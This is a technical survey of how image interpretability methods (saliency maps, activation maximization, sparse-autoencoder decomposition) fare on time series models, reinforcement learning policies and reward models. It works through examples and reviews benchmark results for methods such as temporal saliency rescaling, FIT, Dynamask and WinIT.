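# How well image interpretability methods work on time series, reinforcement learning policies and reward models

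## Three kinds of image method, and what changes when the input is a sequence

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network performs many simple arithmetic operations using numbers called weights, which it learns from examples. Nobody can tell why an input led to a particular output just by reading the weights, so researchers have built tools that give partial answers. They developed many of the best-known tools on image classifiers, networks that take the pixel values of a photograph and return a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "ladybug" or "pineapple".

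Image interpretability methods can be applied to almost any network without changing their formulas. Researchers now use them on networks that forecast sales or classify medical recordings, on agents that play games and control robots, and on reward models, which score what an agent or a language model has done. Whether the explanations still match what the network computes depends partly on properties of photographs that nobody had to spell out while photographs were the usual input.

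Image interpretability methods fall into three kinds. A saliency map scores each part of one input by how much it mattered to the output. Activation maximization constructs an input that activates some part of the network as strongly as possible. Decomposition splits the network's internal activity, or its output, into parts a person can inspect one at a time.

### Saliency maps

Let x be an image, xᵢ one of its pixel values, and f(x) the score that the classifier assigns to one class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the case in which the answer is obvious. If f were linear, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c, the size of the weight wᵢ would show how much pixel i counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of f. The gradient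 saliency of pixel i is therefore

φᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

evaluated at the image in question. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training relies on, gives the whole map. The maps carried real information about location. With a colour segmentation step added, Simonyan and colleagues located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with 46.4% error, although their network had learned from class labels alone. The winning entry, which did not work under that restriction, had 29.9%.

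Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied to image classifiers, does without derivatives. One covers a patch p of the image, runs the network again and records the change:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced).

The replacement may be a grey square, a blur or the background colour, and the score depends on which.

Derivatives have a blind spot where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate it with f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises f by 0.993, yet the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient saliency makes x look nearly irrelevant. The name for this is saturation. Integrated gradients avoid it by averaging the slope along the straight line from a baseline b, the reference input that stands for missing information, to the real input x:

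IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

The scores then add up exactly to f(x) − f(b), but they depend on b. For the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a score of ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct, because each explains the change in f from a different baseline.

Three related methods appear often. Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure how much each part of the input raises the output when the parts are added to the baseline one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map by weighting each channel of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and redistributes it backward, layer by layer, to the pixels, under rules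 that keep the total constant.

### Activation maximization

Saliency explains one prediction. Simonyan and colleagues also wanted a picture of what a class looks like to the network in general, and for that they turned the problem round: hold the weights fixed and search for the image that scores highest,

x* = argmax f(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. The search starts from a blank image and repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises f. They maximized the raw class score and left alone the probability that the network computes from it, because the search can also raise a probability by pushing the other classes down.

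The unaided search tends to produce images that look nothing like photographs. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, attribute this to the gradient, which has large components in fine, high-frequency patterns that natural images mostly lack. The search therefore produces noise that activates the unit strongly but that people can't interpret. The same procedure produces adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Zhu and Cangelosi instead search over the image's frequencies rather than its pixels, and randomly shift, scale and rotate the image between steps so that only robust patterns survive. On three convolutional networks and one vision transformer (a network that handles an image as a set of patches), this produced red-and-black spots for the ladybug unit and yellow-green clusters for the pineapple unit.

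Those pictures look convincing partly because the search is confined to natural-looking images, and it takes further tests to find out how much of the picture comes from the network. The constraint also requires knowing what a natural input looks like.

### Decomposition

The third family looks inside. For a given input, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a vector a. A decomposition writes that vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions plus a remainder:

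a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r.

Each direction d that responds to something is a feature, and its weight z measures how strongly the feature is present. Methods differ in their constraints. Non-negative matrix factorization allows only a few parts and no negative numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of perhaps thousands of directions and is trained to rebuild the activation a from only a handful of them at a time, often with a hard limit such as 32.

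If a is the last layer before the output, and the output is a linear function of it with weights w, the decomposition passes straight through to the score:

f = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·r,

up to a constant. Each term is one feature's contribution, and the sum is exact. It is exact for any directions whatever, though, random ones included, so the exactness is no evidence that the network itself works in those units. In earlier layers the rest of the network stands between a feature and the output, and one has to delete or amplify the feature and run the remaining layers to learn its effect.

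### When an explanation is faithful

A saliency map that highlights a tumour is plausible, but it is faithful only if the tumour is what changed the network's score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise with two conditions, which apply equally well to other networks.

The first is called agreement. An intervention is a deliberate change to the input or to the activations. The explanation implies a predicted change in the output, Δ̂f, and running the network with the intervention gives the actual change, Δf. The explanation agrees with the network if |Δf − Δ̂f| stays within a stated tolerance for every intervention in a stated set. Gradients can fail this test because they describe infinitesimal changes, whereas people usually want to know what happens when part of the input is removed entirely.

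The second condition is validity, which requires interventions to produce only the kinds of input that training covered. If no training image contained a grey square, the network's response to one reflects how it extrapolates and may have little to do with the object the square covers. Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to argue for building explanations into training rather than adding them afterwards, but one can accept the definition without accepting that conclusion.

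Validity can affect a test's results in practice. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of saliency and tracked the network's confidence. A smaller area under the confidence curve means a better map. When they painted patches with an extreme black value, the best method scored 0.346, barely better than a random order at 0.355. When they instead removed the patches from the transformer's computation, the best methods scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. The maps were the same in both tests. The classifier was only 57% accurate and the study covers a single task, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere, but these limits do not easily explain why the scores depended on how patches were removed.

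### The randomization checks, and image methods in 2026

A weaker test than faithfulness checks whether a map depends on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. If a map stays the same once all the learned weights are replaced, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until each had memorized them with over 95% accuracy, then compared the maps with those of a normally trained network.

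Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the network's layers became random, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the backward pass, did not change, and neither did its combination with Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the output of such methods resembles that of an edge detector, which needs neither a network nor training data. Integrated gradients changed only partly. The signs of the scores scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible through several more stages. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, which still shows a bird, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken a randomized network's map for a genuine explanation.

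The test's result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on constructed images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, because its maps picked out the right object and differed from those of a random network. Perhaps the labelled object in an ordinary photograph supplies most of the strong edges, so a good map looks like an edge map. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since, as Sarpong and Commey point out, a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand.

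Image methods still rank differently from one network to another. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 saliency methods on eight image networks. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same ranking on every network. Grad-CAM came first on a standard convolutional network and last on one of the newer transformers in the common test of whether a map's peak falls inside a box around the object. None of the methods they scored against exact object outlines put more than 60% of its weight on the object, compared with 18% for a random map. A standard faithfulness score, which correlates the saliency of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them, was close to zero for every method and could not distinguish between them. They ran that score with few repetitions and one setting, so a more careful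 version might do better.

Similar doubts apply to decomposition. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones whose directions or activation patterns were fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the network's behaviour. For image networks, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that some common scores barely distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one or from random activations, while scores that match features to human labels do distinguish them. The problem may therefore lie as much in the measurements as in the autoencoders, and it remains unsolved for anyone applying these methods to a new kind of input.

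### States, actions and rewards

Many of these networks come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting in an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state s, such as the position on a chessboard or the contents of a game console's memory. The agent receives an observation of that state, perhaps only the pixels on the screen, and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ and returns a number, the reward. The triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition.

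The policy, π(a | s), is the function from what the agent observes to the probability of each action. Training adjusts it to maximize the sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. A value function, V(s), is the network's estimate of that sum from state s onward. The reward function, R(s, a, s′), scores each transition. A designer can write it by hand, or a network can learn it from data, such as people's judgments of which of two outcomes is better, in which case it is called a reward model. Quite different reward functions can have the same best policy (potential shaping is the standard way to construct a pair), which complicates any account of what a reward function favors.

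Before applying a saliency method here, one must choose which number to use as f. It could be the probability of the chosen action, the value estimate or the reward, and these may produce different maps.

### What changes with the input

In a photograph, height and width are both spatial dimensions, and neighbouring pixels in either direction probably belong to the same object. A medical time series is also a grid, with time along one side and variables such as heart rate and blood pressure along the other, but the order of the variables is arbitrary, so a patch covering ten minutes of three adjacent variables doesn't correspond to anything in the patient. A useful map has to identify both the right variable and the right moment, and some maps get only one of them right.

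Neighbouring time steps also tend to contain similar information. A heart rate at 10:01 is usually close to the heart rate at 10:00, and game-playing agents commonly receive a stack of several recent frames that are nearly identical. If a method hides one time step or frame, the model may still get the same information from the next one.

Other inputs are symbols. A chess square either holds a knight or does not, and a shopping history lists products by number. The derivative with respect to a knight entry describes the effect of adding a small fraction of a knight, which cannot happen in a game, and blurring a list of product numbers has no sensible meaning.

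A game-playing agent's training data also covers a narrower range than an image classifier's. The classifier of Simonyan and colleagues learned from 1.2 million varied photographs, while an agent that plays one game has seen only that game's screens, and mainly those its own play led to. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) observe in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that blurring or masking part of a game screen produces an image that no state of the game could generate, so the network's response to it may not be well defined. The problem is worse for activation maximization, which changes the input to raise a score, however far that takes it from the training data.

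Atrey and colleagues add that people want different things explained about agents than about classifiers. A classifier only has to produce a label, but an agent's action changes what it faces next, and most questions about agents concern behaviour over many steps, such as whether the agent is aiming at something or avoiding it. A map can be perfectly faithful to one action probability at one frame and still not answer such a question. Answering it may require changing the game and letting the agent play on.

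Last, hardly anyone can tell by looking whether a map of scores over forty sensor channels, or over a robot's joint angles before and after a movement, makes sense, whereas anyone can see whether a heatmap covers a ladybug. Visual judgment did badly in the randomization checks, so losing it is not entirely bad, but a nonsensical result can pass unnoticed unless someone tests it.

### Two frames with the same information

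A small example shows how repetition alone can set the methods at odds. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are two successive frames, each with the value 1 if a warning light is on and 0 if it is off. The light is on, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew this same function as a tiny network to demonstrate saturation.

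At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so a slight change to either frame doesn't affect the output and both gradients are 0. Blanking either frame leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so occlusion also scores both at 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) follows the path (α, α), where f = min(1, 2α). The derivative with respect to each frame is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so each frame scores 0.5. Shapley values also give each frame 0.5, because the first frame added contributes 1, the second contributes 0, and the scores are averaged over both orders.

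We can test which set of scores is faithful by using each one to predict how much the output will fall when we remove parts of the frames. The predicted fall is the sum of each frame's score times the fraction of that frame removed.

| Intervention | Actual fall in f | Forecast from gradient or occlusion (0, 0) | Forecast from integrated gradients (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank one frame | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
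| Dim both frames by half | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blank both frames | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gradients and occlusion are right about the first two interventions and entirely wrong about the third, so it would be a mistake to read their zeros as "the light does not matter". Integrated gradients correctly account for the whole difference between a lit and an unlit light, but their value of 0.5 is a bad forecast of what happens when one frame drops out. Sarpong and Commey describe a common measure called infidelity, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, for which lower is better. The zeros score better if the tester always blanks a single frame (0 against 0.25), while integrated gradients score better if the tester always blanks both (0 against 1). The ranking of the methods therefore depends on how many frames the tester blanks, a choice that has nothing to do with the network.

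If the two frames always matched in training, the network was never trained on (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the training data don't constrain its output there. Consider a second network, g(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2x₁), which ignores the second frame. f and g give identical outputs whenever the frames match, so such data can't distinguish them. Their gradients at (1, 1) are also all zero. Yet blanking the first frame changes g from 1 to 0, and integrated gradients assigns its frames scores of 1 and 0.

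Blanking the frames one at a time shows which frame the network is wired to, although the resulting inputs are unnatural. Of the three kinds of intervention that blank or split the frames, only blanking both together is supported as a way to explain why the network behaves as it does in use, and it gives the pair a value of 1. Testing single frames on the same basis would require including blanked frames in training, which would probably produce a different network.

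## Saliency maps on synthetic time series with known answers

In real recordings, such as a patient's vital signs, researchers don't know in advance which values a network relies on, so they can't check whether a saliency map is correct. They therefore build artificial series and choose which values carry the signal. If the other values are noise and the network classifies nearly every series correctly, it must be getting its information from the chosen values, and a good map should highlight them.

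*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic comparison of saliency methods on synthetic time series with known answers across several types of network. Most later saliency methods for time series were designed to solve the problem its results revealed.

### Seventy datasets with a planted signal

Each series in the benchmark has 50 variables and 50 time steps, forming a grid of 2,500 cells. Seven random processes generate the background, ranging from plain Gaussian noise to noisy waves and autoregressive series, in which each value depends on the one before. Ismail and colleagues then added 1 to every cell in a chosen block for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class.

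The 70 datasets combine ten layouts for the block with seven processes. In Middle Box, the block is always in the middle of the grid and covers more than 35% of the cells. In Moving Box, its position varies from series to series. Both also come in small versions that cover less than 10%. Rare Time puts the signal in most variables during a short window, while Rare Feature (where "feature" means an input variable) puts it in a few variables for most of the series. In the two positional layouts, the class depends on the block's position, not its sign. Handwritten digits, read as 28 steps of 28 variables, provided an extra case with less regular shapes.

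The benchmark used three types of network. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network, which reads time steps in order and carries a memory forward. A temporal convolutional network slides learned filters along the time axis. A transformer lets every time step draw directly on the others. The benchmark also included a modified LSTM, described below. Ismail and colleagues reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%, since a saliency map can't identify the informative features if the network hasn't learned to use them.

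They tried ten saliency methods on these networks, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, sampled Shapley values and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input. As a control, they shuffled the scores in a randomly chosen method's map across the grid. The control therefore has a realistic mixture of high and low scores but no information about where the signal is.

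### Masking by share of saliency

Removal tests usually remove a fixed number of top-scoring cells, such as a hundred, before measuring the network's accuracy. But saliency falls roughly exponentially with rank, so cells with neighbouring ranks can have very different scores, which a fixed count ignores. Ismail and colleagues instead removed top cells until these accounted for a set share of the map's total saliency, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They also replaced each removed cell with a new value from the process that had generated the background, which was possible only because they knew that process. A refilled series can still look odd, because no training series had a block with holes in it, but each new value is typical of the background.

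They scored the maps against the planted block as well. Write S for the total saliency of a set of cells:

precision = S(selected cells with signal) / S(all selected cells)

recall = S(selected cells with signal) / S(all cells with signal).

Suppose a map selects three cells with scores 5, 3 and 2, and the first two carry signal. Its weighted precision is 8/10, whereas a plain count would give 2/3. If two more signal cells went unselected with a score of 1 each, the weighted recall is also 8/10, although the map selected only two of the four signal cells. A signal cell with a score of exactly zero doesn't reduce this recall, so a map that misses much of the block can still have high recall. The published figures are the areas under the precision and recall curves, plotted against the masked share.

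Even a faithful map can miss most of the block, because the network may need only a small part of it. With Gaussian noise, the average of nine block cells has a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of ⅓, so its sign alone gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. A network could therefore ignore 99% of the block in Middle Box and still classify accurately. Low precision is stronger evidence against a map, since noise cells cannot help the classification. But an imperfectly trained network might still react to noise, and a map that highlighted the noise would then be faithful.

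Another risk is that generating the data may introduce unintended differences between the classes, such as different overall statistics, and a network can learn those and ignore the planted signal. Baer (2026) warns of this in *xaitimesynth*, a software package that standardizes tests with planted signals.

### The right moment, but nearly every variable

Most combinations of network and method failed to recover the block. The maps located the informative time steps fairly well but gave high scores to nearly every variable within them. Ismail and colleagues confirmed this by scoring the time and variable axes separately. On the variable axis, recall was very high and precision very low, as expected when maps select almost every variable.

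Precision and recall depended more on the network than on the saliency method, and there were no clear differences between the ten methods. Changing the network may therefore improve precision and recall more than switching from gradients to Shapley values, although the saliency maps would then explain a different network.

The accuracy test was a poor guide to whether a map had found the signal. On temporal convolutional networks, plain gradients and SmoothGrad produced the steepest fall in accuracy on every dataset, yet the methods with the steepest falls mostly had the lowest precision and recall. For LSTMs, removing the input cells that a map ranked highest did not reduce accuracy clearly more than removing cells chosen by the random control.

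### Vanishing saliency in recurrent networks

A year earlier, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, had found a likely reason for the trouble with LSTMs. An LSTM keeps a memory cₜ and updates it at each step by

cₜ = gₜ × cₜ₋₁ + new information,

where the forget gate gₜ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old memory survives. A small change to the memory at one step therefore reaches the next step multiplied by gₜ, and reaches the end of the series multiplied by all the later forget gates. If every gate is 0.9, a change made 50 steps before the end arrives at about 0.5% of its size. The memory also influences later steps indirectly, through the gates, but those routes shrink too if the recurrent weights are small enough. Gradient saliency measures exactly this surviving effect, so early inputs get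 low scores whatever they contain.

In this test, each series had 100 variables and 100 steps, and the planted block came early, in the middle or late. The overlap between a map and the input values was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The LSTM's overlap was 0.000 for the early and middle blocks and 0.019 for the late one. The early result is weak evidence because the LSTM classified those series with only 53% accuracy, close to chance, and had hardly learned to use the block. The middle result is better evidence because the LSTM reached 98.6% accuracy, which is impossible without using the block, but the map still didn't highlight it.

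Brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested gave a similar result. In the LSTM's saliency maps, over 70% of the top-scoring tenth of cells fell in the rest period, although networks trained on that period alone could not tell the tasks apart.

Their remedy changes the network by adding input-cell attention, which gives the LSTM at every step a learned weighted mixture of all the inputs so far. Gradients then have a short route back to early steps. Overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12 for all three block positions, with 100% accuracy. The measure also compares the map with the noise values, so a perfect score of 1 was out of reach. In the brain scans, removing the top tenth of cells on the ordinary LSTM's own map lowered that LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the cells picked by the modified network's map lowered it by 6%. So the ordinary LSTM did depend on earlier inputs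 that its own gradients did not show.

### The same data read as an image

Temporal convolutional networks have no forget gates, so something else must cause them to mark the wrong variables. To investigate this, the 2020 benchmark tested an ordinary image convolutional network on the Middle Box grids, treating them as images. Its gradients were highest for cells in both an informative time step and an informative variable, whereas the temporal network's gradients on the same data mainly depended on the time step.

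Ismail and colleagues then rearranged the 784 pixels of each handwritten digit into a time series for a temporal convolutional network, using 784 steps of one variable, 392 steps of two variables or 28 steps of 28 variables. The saliency maps were clear for the single-variable version, as they were for the image network, but were already harder to read with two variables.

The same numbers and saliency formula thus gave a good map for one network and a poor one for another. Neither the data nor the formula is enough to cause the failure, so the way the network takes in the data must matter. The comparison can't narrow the cause down much further, because each arrangement required training a new network, which may have learned a different solution, and the digit results rest on a few maps judged by eye.

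Ismail and colleagues conclude that saliency maps fail when an input combines time and variables, because the methods conflate the two. That describes the pattern well, but they leave its exact mathematical cause as an open question. The structure of a temporal convolutional network suggests one candidate. In its simplest form, the first layer takes a weighted sum of all variables at each step, with weights wₖᵢ for filter k and variable i that stay the same throughout the series. By the chain rule, the gradient for variable i at step t is then

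∂f/∂xᵢₜ = Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖₜ,

where δₖₜ is the sensitivity of the output to filter k at step t. All the variables at a step share the same δ values. When the output is sensitive to a step, every variable with a sizeable weight gets a high score there, including those that hold only noise at that moment. An image network's small filters each cover a few neighbouring cells, so distant variables have separate δ values. This is not a proof, because a network with many filters could learn weights that cancel for the noise variables.

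Ismail and colleagues do not recommend treating time series as images. Doing so increases the size of the input and often lowers the model's accuracy.

### Temporal saliency rescaling by hand

The proposed remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works with any saliency method and does not change the network. For each time step, it masks all variables, recomputes the saliency map and adds up the absolute changes in the map's scores to get a time score. Where the time score exceeds a threshold, it masks each variable in turn, recomputes the map and adds up the changes to get a variable score. The final score for a variable at a time step is the product of the two scores.

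The paper's text describes this procedure as masking the variable only at the time step in question, but the printed algorithm sets the variable to zero at every step. The example here uses the one-step version and then shows what the every-step version would give.

Take two variables, a and b, three time steps, and a network with a single filter:

f = Σₜ max(0, aₜ + bₜ − 1).

The signal is a value of 2 and the background is 0.2. Variable a carries the signal at step 1 and variable b at step 3, so a = (2, 0.2, 0.2) and b = (0.2, 0.2, 2). The filter is active at steps 1 and 3, where a + b is 2.2, and inactive at step 2, where it is 0.4. Gradient saliency is therefore 1 for both variables at steps 1 and 3, which marks the correct steps but includes the variable that is only background at each.

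Masking step 1 switches the filter off there, and two saliency scores fall from 1 to 0, so step 1 gets a time score of 2. Step 3 also gets 2. Masking step 2 changes nothing, so it gets 0 and is left out of the next stage, which masks one variable at a time. Masking a at step 1 switches the filter off and gives a variable score of 2. Masking b at step 1 leaves a sum of 2, so the filter stays active, the map doesn't change and b scores 0. At step 3, a scores 0 and b scores 2.

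| Cell | Fall in f when set to zero | Gradient | Rescaled, one-step masking | Rescaled, all-step masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, step 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| b, step 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| a or b, step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, step 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| b, step 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

One-step masking identifies the two signal cells, but all-step masking fails because each variable matters at some point and therefore gets a variable score of 2 at both steps. The two versions agree when only one variable carries the signal, but the method was designed for series in which importance moves between variables.

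The method fails on linear models when combined with gradients. It measures changes in the map, and a linear function has the same gradients at every input. Rescaling would therefore give every cell a score of zero, even though the plain gradients describe the model exactly.

On temporal convolutional networks, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 on Middle Box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on Moving Box. The best unscaled method, an approximation to Shapley values, scored 0.344 and 0.288. Maps from most other methods also improved visibly, but SmoothGrad's did not, perhaps because the noise it adds makes its maps vary between runs. The gains are consistent, but 0.399 is still a poor score because more than a third of the cells in Middle Box carry signal, so even a random map puts over a third of its weight on them.

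The full procedure requires considerable computation. With T steps and N variables, it recomputes the map about T + T(1 − α)N times, where α is the share of steps that the threshold excludes. For a 50 by 50 grid, this means 2,550 maps if the threshold excludes no steps and 300 if it excludes 90% of them. A variant needs only T + N maps, or 100 for this grid, but it masks each variable at all steps and so shares the weakness in the last column of the table. The formula for the full procedure also suggests that its designers intended one-step masking, since masking a variable at all steps would give it the same score at every step, and there would be no reason to compute it again.

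### FIT, Dynamask and WinIT

Rescaling corrects a general-purpose saliency map after it has been computed. Other researchers designed new methods to account for how time series differ from photographs, and tested them mainly on models that make a new prediction at every time step.

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, start from the change in the prediction. Their method, FIT, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities moved when the observations at time t arrived, then subtracts the part of the move that a chosen variable leaves unexplained:

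score = KL(p after all observations ‖ p before) − KL(p after all observations ‖ p after this variable alone).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If a patient's predicted risk jumps and the new blood pressure reading alone produces the same jump, the second term is zero and FIT attributes the whole jump to blood pressure. To find the prediction from one variable alone, FIT fills in the others with plausible values that a separate generative model produces from the patient's history. This avoids the unnatural inputs created by setting values to zero.

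In Tonekaboni and colleagues' State dataset, three variables follow a process that switches between two hidden states, and the state determines which variable sets the label. FIT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.171, compared with 0.041 for integrated gradients. Both scores are low because only the relevant variable at the moment of a switch counted as correct. On a simpler dataset, Spike, where the label changes when one specific variable spikes, occlusion using replacement values drawn from the data scored 0.932 and FIT scored 0.866.

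Dynamask, from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapts an image method that learns which pixels a classifier can do without. Each cell gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the method replaces the cell's value x with

m × x + (1 − m) × μ,

where μ is the average of the same variable at nearby times. An optimizer looks for a mask that preserves the prediction while keeping only a set fraction of the cells, with an optional penalty on abrupt changes over time. Because μ comes from neighbouring values, masking removes a sudden rise in blood pressure but leaves its general level.

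On the State dataset, Dynamask reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.85, compared with 0.79 for integrated gradients. These figures are much higher than FIT's because Crabbé and van der Schaar counted the relevant variable as correct at every time step, not only when the state switched. Integrated gradients marked 87% of the cells as salient and Dynamask marked 32%, close to the correct share of one third.

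They also ran a test that bears on the open question from the 2020 benchmark, replacing the trained network with a formula that adds up the squares of a few chosen cells in a 50 by 50 grid. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all had a precision of at least 0.99, so these methods rarely highlight the wrong cells in a grid of times and variables if the function itself keeps the variables separate. This fits the view that the trouble begins in how trained networks mix their inputs. Dynamask's advantage was in recall, which was 0.58 against at most 0.16 for the other methods when few variables mattered. Some of that advantage probably arises because Dynamask pushes mask values toward 0 or 1, and a cell with a score close to 1 counts as found at almost any threshold.

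*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) introduces WinIT, a method for series in which an observation may affect the prediction only some steps later and neighbouring readings largely repeat one another. To score a variable's value at time a for the prediction at time b, WinIT takes the effect of removing the variable from a to b and subtracts the effect of removing it from a + 1 to b. Suppose the decisive value comes at step 3 and the prediction changes at step 5. Removing steps 3 to 5 alters the prediction and removing steps 4 to 5 does not, so step 3 gets a high score. Step 2 gets a low score because both removals include step 3. WinIT averages these scores over a window of later predictions and, like FIT, uses a generative model to fill in the removed values.

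To test delay, Leung and colleagues modified Spike so that the label changes two steps after the spike. They compared the methods on one kind of recurrent network, by precision-recall area:

| Method | Spike | Delayed Spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |
| Occlusion with values from the data | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
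| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |

FIT's score drops sharply with a delay of only two steps, because it scores each observation only by the change in prediction at the same time step. WinIT needs a window at least as long as the delay, and its score on Delayed Spike levels off once the window covers three steps. Dynamask's lead on State depends on interpolating between tied scores, which are common in its nearly binary masks. Without interpolation, its area falls from 0.278 to 0.038, while the other methods' figures hardly change.

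### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Learned masks remain the leading approach to explaining time series models, according to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), and *CoLaX* (2026) still uses Dynamask and WinIT as baselines. Much of the recent work tries to keep masked series realistic. TimeX++, from *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trains one network to choose the mask and another to fill in the masked parts. A penalty keeps the completed series close to the training distribution, so the classifier is less likely to receive an off-distribution input.

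It is doubtful, however, that the specialized methods outperform integrated gradients. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) tested them again on a network with a single recurrent layer. On Switch-Feature, a harder variant of State that Tonekaboni and colleagues also introduced, integrated gradients had a precision area of 0.918, FIT 0.522 and Dynamask 0.362. Jang and colleagues also removed cells one at a time, from the highest score down, and added up the changes in the prediction. By that measure, integrated gradients scored 0.196, FIT 0.106 and Dynamask 0.069. Two other mask-learning methods recovered the planted cells better than integrated gradients, but removing their top cells changed the prediction less. Researchers disagree about how to score such maps, which may explain some of the reversal.

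Jang and colleagues' own method, TIMING, changes the path used by integrated gradients. The standard path scales the entire series up together from an all-zero baseline, so the series keeps its shape and the method never measures the effect of breaking a relationship between time steps. TIMING holds randomly chosen segments at their real values, scales only the rest and averages over many such choices. This also keeps the intermediate series closer to real ones, but the scores no longer add up to the change in output. The gain on Switch-Feature was small, from 0.196 to 0.208 on the one-at-a-time measure and from 0.918 to 0.926 in precision.

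In *ShapeX* (2025), integrated gradients outperformed three newer methods on LSTMs, the networks on which saliency methods did poorly in 2020. Its areas under the precision-recall curve on two synthetic datasets were 0.475 and 0.514, compared with 0.400 and 0.418 for Dynamask, 0.377 and 0.480 for TimeX++, and about 0.20 on both for WinIT.

The highest recent scores come from the network in *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to be explainable. It sorts each variable's values into a few bins and counts how often each bin occurs in every short segment of the series. It then multiplies these counts by learned descriptions of the same segments, adds up the products over time and passes the sum to a linear output layer. Because each segment adds its own term to the sum and the output layer is linear, one can calculate how much each segment contributed to the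 output.

TimeSliver's area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.94 and 0.99 on four synthetic datasets. Integrated gradients scored between 0.36 and 0.73 and TimeX++ between 0.59 and 0.95, while a random control scored at most 0.35. Those methods explained an ordinary convolutional network, so the scores partly reflect differences between networks, as they did with input-cell attention. TimeSliver scores only time steps, not variables, and identifying which variable mattered was the harder part of the problem in 2020.

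The best recent evidence on whether saliency methods can tell variables apart comes from Jang and colleagues' results on State, which has three variables. A map that marked all three whenever one mattered would have a precision of about a third at most. DeepLIFT, a general-purpose method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input, reached a precision of 0.926. So general-purpose methods can tell variables apart in some recurrent networks, at least when there are three variables and the network makes a prediction at every step. The 2020 benchmark had fifty variables and a single label at the end of each series, and these results do not show which of those differences matters.

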